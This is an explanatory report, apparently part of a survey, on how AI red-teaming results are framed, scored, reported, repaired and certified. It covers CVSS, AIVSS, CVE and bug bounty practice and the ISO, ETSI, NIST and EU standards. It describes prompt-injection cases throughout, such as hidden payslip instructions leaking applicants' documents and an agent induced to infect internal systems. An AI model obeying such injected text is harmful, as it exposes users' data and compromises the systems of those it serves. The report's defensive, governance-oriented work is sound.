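Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, measured how much the instructions alone can change the result. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from "make the AI behave badly" to a named risk with its own list of subcategories. They then took the instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. One AI attacker produced 100 attacks from each version and tried them on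 five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they left it undefined. A typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical change of target model. Someone comparing two models tested by different teams could therefore mistake a difference in instructions for a difference in safety.

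The experiment used a language model as the attacker, and people might respond differently to the same instructions. The examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so other features of those texts may explain part of the effect attributed to the examples and definitions. All the attacks sought harmful output, so the figures may not apply to prompt injection against agents. The critical literature is also less independent than it looks, because Feffer, Anusha Sinha and Hoda Heidari co-wrote the 2024 review, the 2026 experiment and *From Firewalls to Frontiers*.

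Still, the experiment is a strong reason to publish, or at least describe, the instructions. The 2024 review lists four other items as the minimum to report: the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, what the owner did about the findings, and what other evaluations the system went through. Ren's interviews suggest also reporting whether the owner narrowed or stopped the test.

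If the letting agency announced only that it had "red-teamed the chatbot before launch", applicants would learn almost nothing about what it had tested. It could instead say that three testers spent ten days using ordinary customer accounts to try to get other applicants' documents out of the live version. Of their 2,000 attempts through the chat window and uploaded files, 14 succeeded, all through uploaded files. After the agency removed the chatbot's access to payslips, the same attacks failed. The agency could also say that nobody tested for illegal advice or unfair treatment.

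Owners sometimes object that such details would help attackers. That justifies withholding working attacks, at least until there is a remedy, but not everything else. Feffer and colleagues suggest in the 2026 paper that an owner who can't publish the exact instructions should describe their main features, such as their length, the harms they named and whether they gave examples. Costs are even safer to publish, yet none of the six exercises in the 2024 review had a complete published cost figure.

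## How AI flaws are scored, reported and repaired

When a tester finds a flaw, the owner has to decide how urgent it is, other users of the same product may need a warning, and somebody has to repair it. For ordinary software flaws, security teams have a common severity score and a public register. They also use both for AI flaws, but neither fits well. Repair is even harder than scoring and reporting. In one testing firm's data, clients had fixed only 38% of their serious AI flaws.

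### How CVSS grades a flaw

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) grades a flaw from 0 to 10. In version 4.0, an analyst answers questions about how hard the attack is, such as whether it works over the internet, needs an account, or depends on a user doing something. The analyst also answers questions about harm to confidentiality, integrity (whether data and systems stay correct) and availability, both in the flawed system and in others connected to it. A calculator turns the answers into a score. Scores of 9 or more are critical, 7 to 8.9 high, 4 to 6.9 medium, and anything lower is low.

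For example, OWASP gives a score of 9.3 to a case in which an attacker slips malicious code into a free software library, and the code runs as soon as a victim's system loads the library. The score is high because the attacker needs no account or help from a user and takes over the whole machine. A programming mistake that leaves gaps in a log scores 5.3, because the system keeps working and the only damage is to its records.

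CVSS scores depend partly on opinion. The US standards agency NIST (2022) examined how well the main equation in version 3 captured the views of the experts who maintain CVSS.

AI flaws are harder to score because CVSS has no input for how often an attack succeeds. Its attack complexity metric, for instance, is either low or high. A prompt injection that works 2% of the time could therefore get the same score as one that works 90% of the time. This matters less for ordinary software, where an attack that works once will usually work again under the same conditions.

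The harm is also hard to score because it depends on what the agent can do. In one of OWASP's two examples of prompt injection, the attacker slowly steers an online assistant into giving inaccurate answers, and the flaw scores 2.1. In the other, the attacker gets an agent with code generation tools to infect a company's internal systems, and the flaw scores 9.4. The second attack is also easier, but much of the difference comes from the agent's tools and connections. An analyst scoring one company's agent can account for these, but a supplier that publishes a single score for a product can't know what each customer has connected to it.

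### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), now at version 0.8, starts with the CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to the agent's characteristics. The assessor rates ten of them at 0, 0.5 or 1:

- acting without human approval
- powerful tools
- control through ordinary language
- use of information about its surroundings
- variable behaviour
- decisions that are hard to trace
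- lasting memory
- changing identities or permissions
- working with other agents
- modifying itself

The score then comes from two formulas:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten ratings ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. OWASP sets the first two values close together partly because a prompt injection is usually ordinary text, which attackers can reuse without programming. The mitigation factor is 1 if defences are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong and tested.

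The table works through both prompt injection examples. The last row applies the factor for strong mitigation, which OWASP's own examples leave out.

| | Assistant gives wrong answers | Agent infects internal systems |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 score | 2.1 (low) | 9.4 (critical) |
| Sum of the ten ratings | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| Uplift | 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98 | 0.6 × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.52 |
| AIVSS score, no mitigation | 7.1 (high) | 9.9 (critical) |
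| AIVSS score, strong mitigation | 4.7 (medium) | 6.6 (medium) |

The first flaw's rating rises from low to high. According to OWASP, a jump this large means the main problem is how the company has deployed the agent, so the company should reduce the agent's autonomy, tools or memory rather than concentrate on the technical flaw. This advice is useful because an owner who saw only the CVSS score of 2.1 might have done nothing.

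But the result depends heavily on the assessor's judgement. OWASP rates the assistant 1 for self-modification because the attack changes its goal. By OWASP's own definitions, a system that can update only its prompts or settings should get 0.5, and one that can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code, should get 1. A rating of 0.5 would lower the score to 6.7 and the flaw's severity from high to medium.

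AIVSS also bunches flaws at the top of the scale. CVSS rates three of OWASP's ten worked examples critical, three high, three medium and one low, while AIVSS rates seven critical and three high. OWASP advises treating scores in the same band as equal, so AIVSS would give an owner with all ten flaws less help than CVSS in deciding what to fix first. Scores for real findings may be more spread out than those for these examples, which illustrate OWASP's core risks and assume no mitigation.

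OWASP recognises that attacks on agents may succeed only some of the time and wants assessors to consider probability, but AIVSS has no input for a measured success rate either. It raises the score for variable behaviour, so an agent that obeyed a malicious email one time in ten could score higher than one that obeyed it every time. AIVSS accounts for defences only through its three mitigation levels. Anthropic's probes, which cut an attacker's success rate by about four-fifths, would probably count as partial mitigation and lower the score by 17%.

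Even the best defences can't lower a score by more than a third, because OWASP assumes that some risk always remains. It calls this limit provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work. The AIVSS team is also developing a decision tree, based on the existing SSVC method, to help owners choose how to respond to a score.

### Which AI flaws get a CVE entry

The CVE List, the public register of software flaws, gained 48,171 entries in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). At a CVE Program forum in July, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that an entry identifies a flaw but doesn't establish whether an organisation should fix it first (CVE Program, 2026).

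To qualify for an entry, a flaw has to be a weakness that somebody can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) argues that many important reports of bias may not fit this definition. For example, if the letting agency's chatbot offered fewer viewings to people who write in one dialect, the problem would probably not qualify.

A flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and track tasks, did qualify. An attacker could use prompt injection to get the contents of a private issue, GitLab's term for a task in a project. A researcher with the username joaxcar reported the flaw through GitLab's bug bounty programme. The vulnerability entry, as copied by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, lists the affected versions, from 16.0 up to the repaired releases 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. Customers could therefore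 check their version and update it, as with any other software flaw.

The same entry lists a medium CVSS score of 6.4, but it also includes an assessment in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rated the technical impact as "total". CISA recorded no exploitation and judged that attackers couldn't automate the attack. The 6.4 score uses CVSS version 3.1, so an assessor would have to score the flaw again under version 4.0 before using AIVSS.

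Weakness type CWE-1427 covers prompts that leave a model unable to tell a user's input from the developer's instructions. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public database of flaws, lists 19 CVE entries of this type. The newest, from October 2026, is also in GitLab. Nineteen is small next to 48,171, but the true count may be higher because analysts may file a prompt injection under another type, such as the data leak it causes.

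People disagree about whether a model itself can have a CVE entry. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that the entry should nearly always go to the application or to the framework, the software that loads and runs the model. It argues that an entry should identify a specific weakness that somebody can fix, and that because all models are open to certain attacks, an entry for one model would only repeat a fact about models in general. NVIDIA makes a possible exception for a model that an attacker has poisoned, because users can identify the affected file.

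NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, where the fault is in the application that passes unsafe commands to the database, not in the database itself. The comparison has limits. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection, but David C argued that they can't fully prevent prompt injection. Assigning the flaw to the application makes sense because its owner can limit the damage, even though the owner can't remove the cause.

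The people who run the register have struggled with the question too. In January 2025, CVE Program (2025) minutes described "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey about it. By October, a working group had drafted a playbook on when AI flaws, including prompt injection, should get an entry. The group told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in applications, and the board discussed the need for precise guidance. The July 2026 forum attracted more than 700 registrations, but it was about flaws that AI tools find in software, which is AI-enabled security work.

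OpenAI assigns CVE entries for its own products. Under its November policy (OpenAI, 2025), it generally assigns them to flaws in software it distributes but not to flaws on its servers, presumably because customers have nothing to update. The policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and flaws found through OpenAI's normal internal security work. The resignation-letter attack on Atlas would therefore not get an entry, since OpenAI's own automated attacker found it. Without an entry, a company whose staff used Atlas has no standard label for the attack and no list of affected versions to check.

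| Flaw | CVE entry? |
|---|---|
| A framework runs malicious code while loading a model | Yes, for the framework, in NVIDIA's view |
| Prompt injection in software that customers install | Yes, in GitLab's case |
| Prompt injection in a service on the supplier's servers | Generally not at OpenAI |
| Jailbreak or hallucination | Not at OpenAI |
| Deliberately poisoned model | Possibly, in NVIDIA's view |
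| Biased output without an attacker | Probably not |

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is a separate register that accepts reports of AI flaws from contributors. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts only 40 vulnerability entries in AVID, all from 2022 and 2023. AVID also focuses on flaws from the development stage, so it does little to help users of live systems.

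### What bug bounty programmes accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors handle flaws reported by outsiders, whether or not the vendors pay for reports through a bug bounty programme. They found that 36% of the vendors had no established way to report a flaw, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

The policies that mentioned AI put some flaws in scope much more often than others. Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) was in scope 90% of the time and prompt injection 71%, compared with 45% for harmful output, 27% for jailbreaks and 17% for hallucinations. These percentages can describe at most 48 of the 264 vendors, because the rest didn't mention AI at all.

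Vendors therefore tend to accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security problems and reject complaints about what a model writes. That makes some sense, because a vendor can't issue a separate fix for every wrong answer. But Piao and colleagues also found that most public AI incidents concern content, so people often have nowhere to report the most common kind of problem.

OpenAI divides reports of AI flaws between several programmes. Its *Safety Bug Bounty* accepts prompt injection by a third party if the attacker's text can "reliably" hijack a user's agent, even when the flaw doesn't qualify as a security vulnerability. OpenAI's safety and security teams may pass reports to each other, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. A researcher might therefore earn a reward for a prompt injection that never gets a CVE entry.

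According to Gend's *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty*, a summary of the rules, an attack must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. This saves reviewers a lot of work, because a reviewer who tries an attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed within five tries. An attack that works 2% of the time would need about 150 tries for a similar chance. But the rule also excludes some dangerous attacks. Either of the two successful attacks in the email assistant example could steal a confidential file, yet neither would qualify because they worked only 24% of the time.

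Jailbreaks can still earn a bounty if they could cause enough harm. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* describes a private programme that pays for universal jailbreaks that defeat the company's test of biological safeguards. OpenAI has raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000.

### What HackerOne's figures measure

HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, announced on 1 October 2025 that valid reports of AI vulnerabilities had risen by 210% in a year and valid reports of prompt injection by 540% (HackerOne, 2025). The latest year in the comparison ran from July 2024 to June 2025, according to HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025). Both figures are widely quoted, but they count what researchers reported, so they are not evidence that real attacks grew by the same amount.

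Much of the increase in AI reports probably came from more people looking for AI flaws. The number of programmes that had AI in scope, or received a valid AI report, rose by 270% to 1,121. Valid AI reports rose by about 210%, so the average number per programme fell by about 16%. The share of surveyed researchers who focus on AI rose from 9% to 19%. HackerOne classed 35% of the increase in AI reports as safety issues, such as ethical misuse, rather than security issues.

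Growth may have slowed sharply since then. According to HackerOne (2026), valid AI reports rose 222% over two years. If HackerOne counted the same way both times, AI reports grew by only about 4% in the second year, while valid reports of all kinds grew by about 9%. The comparison is uncertain because HackerOne seems to have changed its categories. The 2026 report includes a category that the earlier report did not list, system prompt leakage (getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions), which rose 557% in two years.

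### How many AI flaws get repaired

The best-known data on repair comes from Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests. The table combines figures from its *State of LLM Security Report 2025* and *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026).

| | AI, 2025 | AI, 2026 | Comparison, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings with a high or critical rating | 32% | 32% | 12% overall |
| High-risk flaws that clients fixed | 21% | 38.4% | 77.3% for APIs |
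| Time to fix, for the flaws they fixed | 19 days | 36 days | |

Clients are fixing a larger share of serious AI flaws than before, but still only half the share they fix in APIs. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* puts the share of serious AI flaws that stay open at two in three, rounded up from 62%.

The repair times are less reliable. Cobalt's 2026 article gives both figures as medians, but Cobalt's 2025 report gave the 19 days as a mean. A few very slow repairs can raise a mean a lot while barely changing a median, so the two figures may not be comparable. Both also exclude unfixed flaws, so a typical serious AI flaw probably stays open for longer than 36 days.

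Cobalt argues that repair times rose because clients had dealt with the easy flaws and moved on to harder ones. It had already attributed the 19 days to easy repairs a year earlier, before the figure rose, though the explanation is convenient for a company reporting on its own clients. Alternatively, clients may have finally fixed some old flaws, which would raise both the repair rate and the repair time. Repair times are also a poor guide to progress. In HackerOne's data on flaws of all kinds, average repair time fell from 135 days to 62 in two years, but the number of open valid reports rose by 131%.

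The 32% figure depends on how testers rate severity. If they give extra weight to an agent's abilities, as AIVSS does, AI flaws will look more serious than ordinary ones partly because of the scoring scale. Cobalt treats the unchanged figure as proof that the problem isn't just due to first-year inexperience. But the 2025 figure combined tests from 2022 to 2025, and the 2026 report used five years of data. If the two figures share many tests, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

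The mix of flaws found in Cobalt's AI tests also changed. In 2024, SQL injection was the most common finding, at 19.4%, and prompt injection made up 11.5%. In the 2026 data, prompt injection made up 37.6%. Testers may have found more of it, or Cobalt may have changed how it sorts findings.

All these figures describe companies that chose to buy tests from Cobalt. These companies may be more careful than others, or have riskier products, and the group changes from year to year. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* counts more than 2,700 organisations, but that total covers tests of every kind, and AI tests may be a small part of it. The independent Cyentia Institute analysed the data, which gives some confidence in the calculations but doesn't make the clients representative. Cobalt also sells the continuous testing it recommends as a remedy. Its data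 is good evidence that repair is difficult even for companies that pay to find their flaws, but it can't establish a repair rate for AI systems in general.

The reported fall in staff confidence, from 64% to 51%, comes from a separate survey of 450 security professionals. Cobalt describes it as confidence in keeping up with the security implications of AI adoption. The 64% doesn't appear in Cobalt's 2025 report, but 36% of respondents in that report thought demand for generative AI had outpaced their security team's ability to manage it, and the 64% is apparently everyone else. In its 2026 article, Cobalt describes the 51% as organisations that feel "well-equipped" to address AI threats. A person could disagree that demand had outpaced their team without feeling well-equipped. If the question stayed the same, a 13-point fall is too large to put down to chance, but if it changed, some of the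 fall may come from the wording.

### Why repair is slow

Prompt injection has no complete fix, so the owner of an AI system often has no patch to install and may not control the model either. Gunter Ollman, Cobalt's chief technology officer, attributes the poor repair rate largely to problems inside models, which security staff "often cannot fix directly". A company that rents a model can report the problem and wait for a better version, but Piao and colleagues found that many vendors have no channel for such reports.

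Ollman and NVIDIA also disagree about the source of the problem. Ollman blames the models, while NVIDIA blames the applications around them, so it is unclear who should act. Suppose hidden instructions in a payslip can make the letting agency's chatbot leak another applicant's documents. The model's supplier could train the model to resist such instructions, the agency's developers could remove the chatbot's access to payslips, or the agency's managers could decide that the chatbot doesn't need to read them. Each can reasonably expect one of the others to deal with the flaw.

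Managers may not know that repairs are late. In Cobalt's survey, 57% of senior executives believed their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixing flaws, but only 15% of practitioners agreed. The question covered all kinds of flaws, and AI flaws are unlikely to be an exception, given their low repair rate.

People can disagree about whether a company's change has fixed a flaw. The company in the email assistant example added an approval step, but the model might still follow an attacker's instructions and prepare a message with a confidential file. One tester might close the finding because the file can't be sent without approval, while another might keep it open because the injection still works. Repair rates like Cobalt's depend on whether testers count such flaws as fixed.

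## Standards and certificates for AI systems

Customers may want proof that an AI product meets an agreed level of security, even if some of its flaws cannot be fully fixed. None of the main international, European or American standards yet supports a certificate of this kind. The standards bodies have published or drafted several documents on AI security since 2025, but most lack an agreed test. The best-established certificate covers how a company manages AI and provides little evidence of whether its products resist attack.

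### What a product certificate needs

A product certificate depends on a requirement, a test, a competent assessor and a body that recognises the assessor. For a fire door, the requirement might be to hold back a fire for 30 minutes. The test specifies the furnace temperature and what counts as a failure, so that two laboratories would reach the same verdict on the same door. A laboratory with the right equipment and staff runs the test. An accreditation body, usually a national one, checks the laboratory, because few buyers could do that themselves.

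A standard could easily require that no outsider can make the email assistant in the earlier worked example send out a confidential file, but a test of that requirement is much harder to write. The test would have to specify the number of attempts, the strength of the attacks and the attack success rate that counts as a failure, all of which OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance leave to testers. An AI supplier may also replace the model within months, whereas a fire door stays the same after its test. A useful certificate would therefore have to name the version and state which changes invalidate the certificate.

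A supplier can also declare that its product meets a standard without using an outside assessor. Such declarations are common and often honest, but the buyer has to take the supplier's word for it.

### ISO's guidance and ISO's certificate

ISO and IEC, which write international standards, published ISO/IEC 27090 on security threats to AI systems on 14 October 2026. According to its official scope, the document "aims to provide information to organizations" about these threats and how to detect and mitigate them (ISO/IEC, 2026). It is therefore guidance and sets no requirements that an auditor could check, so a buyer who sees the words "certified to ISO/IEC 27090" should ask the supplier what they mean.

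The guidance covers at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection, with about a page of advice on each, according to *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page on IsecT's information site ISO27001security. In that page's assessment, the guidance concentrates on deliberate attacks and neglects accidents, design flaws and insiders. Leaving out accidents is reasonable in a document about AI security, but neglecting insiders is harder to justify because they can also be attackers.

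Companies can get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to control its use or development of AI. An auditor from a certification firm reads the documents, interviews staff and checks whether people follow the procedures. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certification firms, and accreditation bodies can use it to decide which firms to recognise.

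ISO/IEC 42001 therefore has all four parts of the chain, but the auditor assesses an organisation and not a product. A company could list prompt injection in its risk register, make a manager responsible for it, accept the risk, review that decision every year, and pass the audit even if its chatbot leaks other people's payslips. The certificate still has some value, since most of the breached organisations that IBM studied had no finished AI policy.

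### ETSI's baseline requirements

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is closer to a product standard. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and announced it in January. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal and contain 72 provisions. Of these, 49 include a requirement, marked by "shall", and 23 contain only recommendations, marked by "should".

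Several requirements address problems that testers and researchers have described. Developers and operators (ETSI's word for organisations that deploy or maintain an AI system) must limit the system's permissions on other systems to what it needs, which is close to David C's advice on containing prompt injection. They must also publish a way to report flaws, which many of the vendors Piao and colleagues studied didn't have. If developers can't resolve a security threat, they must tell the operators, who must tell the users.

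ETSI requires developers to test an AI system before they release it, and operators to test it before they deploy it. It only recommends that they use independent testers, that developers share their findings with operators, and that developers test again after a major update. It doesn't specify how many attempts testers should make, how strong the attacks should be, or what result counts as a pass.

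One provision requires developers and operators to make sure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Given what adaptive attackers have achieved, a literal reading would probably rule out every LLM agent, while almost any system could meet a loose one. ETSI accepts in another provision that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible, was less careful in ETSI's announcement, where he promised organisations "full confidence" in AI systems that are secure by design.

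The missing test is supposed to come from a companion conformity assessment document, TS 104 216, which ETSI describes as guidance on how to evaluate AI systems against the provisions. In January 2026, a notice on Wired-Gov, a British public-sector news service, described it as "currently in development". ETSI's *A world first* (2026), published in May, names several other supporting documents but not this one, so it is safest to treat TS 104 216 as unfinished. Without it, two assessors could reasonably interpret "withstand" differently.

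National standards bodies in Europe had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any national standards that conflicted with it. This spreads the standard across Europe but doesn't require companies to follow it.

### The American drafts

In the United States, NIST has two relevant projects, both unfinished. One, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025), came out as a preliminary draft on 16 December. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risks, to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks made with AI. Only the first is AI security, so a company could say that it follows the profile when it has mainly bought AI tools for its security team.

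Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026. In August, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) said that a January discussion would inform the "next draft", so the profile was not yet final. Participants had asked for consistent terms and asked how stable the profile would be over time.

The other project is NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*. SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies have to use, and an overlay adapts controls from it to a particular kind of system. NIST plans overlays for five cases: LLM assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. So far it has released a concept paper, in August 2025, and an early discussion draft of an annotated outline for predictive AI, in January 2026. It has not released an outline for either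 of the agent cases.

The project's name included "Securing AI Systems" until 20 October 2026, when NIST changed it because an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The planned cases for the overlays still include ordinary assistants and predictive models, although the new name could suggest a future AI far beyond human ability. NIST's earlier documents keep the old wording, so readers will see both names.

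### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, although this requirement doesn't apply yet. High-risk systems include those used for listed purposes, such as recruitment, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices.

The fifth paragraph of Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, protections must include measures against poisoned training data, poisoned models, inputs that make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The CV-scoring tool in David C's example would probably fall under this rule. An office email assistant or a general browser agent usually would not, so many systems exposed to prompt injection are outside Article 15.

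The article doesn't specify how much resistance is enough. EU product law usually leaves such details to harmonised standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks that a published standard accurately reflects the law, then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the parts of the law the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Suppliers may comply in another way, but then they have to demonstrate compliance themselves.

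CEN and CENELEC, the other two European standards organisations that the EU recognises, are writing the standard for Article 15. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft known as prEN 18282, promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a protection is adequate. Its testing chapter has clauses on adversarial tests, what testers should assume the attacker knows, red teaming and acceptance criteria. These are the right subjects, but the clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, so it has little room for exact thresholds.

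The draft may also suit older kinds of AI better than agents. Its separate measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning take up about two pages. Threats to generative AI, including LLMs, get one clause of about a page at most, although the draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection elsewhere. Ordinary security is outside its scope, so a supplier would need other standards for that.

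If a technique in the draft standard isn't reasonably attainable, suppliers could use another measure and justify it in their technical documentation. The draft doesn't guarantee protection against all possible attacks, which is more realistic than promising "full confidence".

CEN-CENELEC planned to send the draft standard prEN 18282 out for national comment, a stage called the enquiry, in August 2025, but did not do so until 7 May 2026. The enquiry in Germany ran until 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN. The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité lists the standard as still under development.

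Two finished European standards are easy to confuse with it. EN 18286 has been a harmonised standard for the AI Act since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported the Commission's announcement five days later. But the standard covers quality management, so complying with it doesn't show that a system resists attack. ETSI's EN 304 223 covers security, and ETSI says it can support the Act. However, the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry lists "None" under directives or regulations, so a declaration of compliance with EN 304 223 doesn't appear to give a supplier the presumption of conformity.

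### The postponement

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply to the listed purposes from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and the date for AI safety components in products to 2 August 2028. The lawmakers' reasons included late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

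The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, could still be ready before the first deadline. CEN-CENELEC said in late October 2025 that the enquiry for EN 18286 would start within weeks, and that standard gained legal effect about a year later. If prEN 18282 took a similar time from its own enquiry, the Commission would recognise it around spring 2027. This is a rough estimate from one precedent, and national bodies could reject the draft or demand changes.

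The standards bodies have also shortened their procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a measure it calls exceptional and temporary, which lets them skip the final vote if the enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry then wait for the next version, so a weak acceptance criterion might be published even if a security tester points it out during the enquiry. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards bodies do this work.

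Even when a standard is finished, an outside assessor won't always check the systems it covers. Among the systems on the Act's list of purposes, only biometric ones currently involve outside assessors, so the supplier of a CV-scoring tool will check its own product. For AI built into other products, the need for an outside assessment depends on the law for that product, and under the regulation, adding high-risk AI doesn't automatically require one.

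Where the law requires an outside assessment, national authorities designate the assessors, called notified bodies. To avoid a shortage of assessors, firms that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That permission ends about six months before the product rules apply, so these firms will need a full designation to continue.

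Suppliers may also meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. A high-risk AI system that meets that law's essential requirements counts as compliant, as far as the supplier's declaration covers that part of Article 15. Standards for this route have only begun to appear. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first to 18 November 2026.

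Systems already on sale get a further exemption. If a supplier has sold at least one unit of a type before the deadline, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new rules until it makes a significant change to the design. Suppliers and regulators may disagree about whether switching to a new AI model counts as a significant change. If it does, some suppliers will have a reason to keep the old one, even when the new one resists prompt injection better.

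### A private alternative

Private schemes can move faster because one organisation can write the requirements, choose the tests and approve the assessors. For example, a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025 and planned to revise it every quarter, whereas ISO/IEC 27090 took four years to write. To certify an agent, auditors review the supplier's controls and testers attack the agent. The scheme covers security and other areas, such as privacy and reliability.

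The company has a commercial interest in the scheme because it offers insurance for AI agents and benefits when more suppliers seek certificates. The insurance may make the company stricter, since it has a reason to reject weak agents if it pays for their failures. That incentive is weaker if another firm pays the claims. Unlike the fire door laboratory, the scheme also lacks outside recognition, since the company decides who may audit against its standard. A buyer should therefore ask for the test results as well as the certificate.

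OWASP's verification standard is another quick source of requirements, but it has no recognised assessors. The table shows which parts of the chain each of the other instruments has.

| Instrument | Status, early December 2026 | Requirement | Test | Assessor and recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Final | Guidance only | None | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Final | For an organisation | Management audit | Certification firms, which accreditation bodies recognise |
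| ETSI EN 304 223 | Final | For AI systems | TS 104 216, apparently unfinished | None set out in the standard |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Draft | Voluntary guidance | None | None |
| NIST overlays | Concept paper and one outline | Planned | None yet | None yet |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | For high-risk AI systems | A chapter in the draft | Often the supplier itself, sometimes a notified body |
| AIUC-1 | In use | For AI agents | Audit and technical tests | Auditors whom the company approves |

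### What a buyer can infer

Suppose the letting agency from earlier is choosing a new chatbot and wants to know whether hidden instructions in one applicant's payslip could expose another applicant's documents. A supplier offers an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, its own declaration that the chatbot meets EN 304 223, and a penetration test report.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Declaration against EN 304 223 | Penetration test report |
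|---|---|---|---|
| What somebody examined | How the supplier manages AI | The product and the supplier's practices | A named version of the chatbot |
| Who did so | An outside certification firm | The supplier | The testers named in the report |
| What the agency may infer | The supplier has a process for AI risks and follows it | The supplier says it tested the chatbot and limited its permissions | The listed attacks had the reported results |
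| What remains unknown | Whether anyone attacked the chatbot | How hard anyone attacked it, and with what result | How it resists other attacks, or resists any attack after a change |

The agency should first check that the ISO certificate covers the team that builds the chatbot, because a company can have only part of its organisation certified. If the team is covered, the agency can reasonably expect somebody at the supplier to be responsible for the payslip risk, but it can't tell from the certificate whether that person reduced the risk or accepted it.

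The declaration is useful because it lets the agency ask for specific things. ETSI requires the supplier to disclose the threats it couldn't resolve, so a declaration with no mention of prompt injection would be a bad sign. But the supplier could meet every requirement and still refuse to share its test findings, since ETSI only recommends sharing them. If the agency wants to follow the standard as an operator, it also has to test the chatbot before putting it into service, whatever the supplier has done.

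The agency can answer the payslip question directly only from the penetration test report, and only if the testers uploaded documents with hidden instructions. If they made 300 independent attempts and none succeeded, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate. The agency would learn nothing about payslips from a report that covers only the login page and the server, however thorough it is.

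Tomkiel (2026) argues in *How a Penetration Test Builds Customer Trust &amp; Strengthens ISO 42001 Certification* that an ISO 42001 certificate shows a company has processes, while a penetration test "proves those processes work effectively". Josh Tomkiel helps run penetration testing at Schellman, an assessment firm that sells such tests. Tomkiel's distinction is right, but "proves" is too strong for a test that samples a few hundred attacks.

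If the agency could have only one document, it should choose a relevant and recent test report. The ISO certificate would become more useful over a long contract, because the agency would depend on the supplier to keep dealing with new attacks. The agency could also write ETSI's recommendation on updates into the contract, so that the supplier has to repeat the tests and share the results whenever it changes the model.

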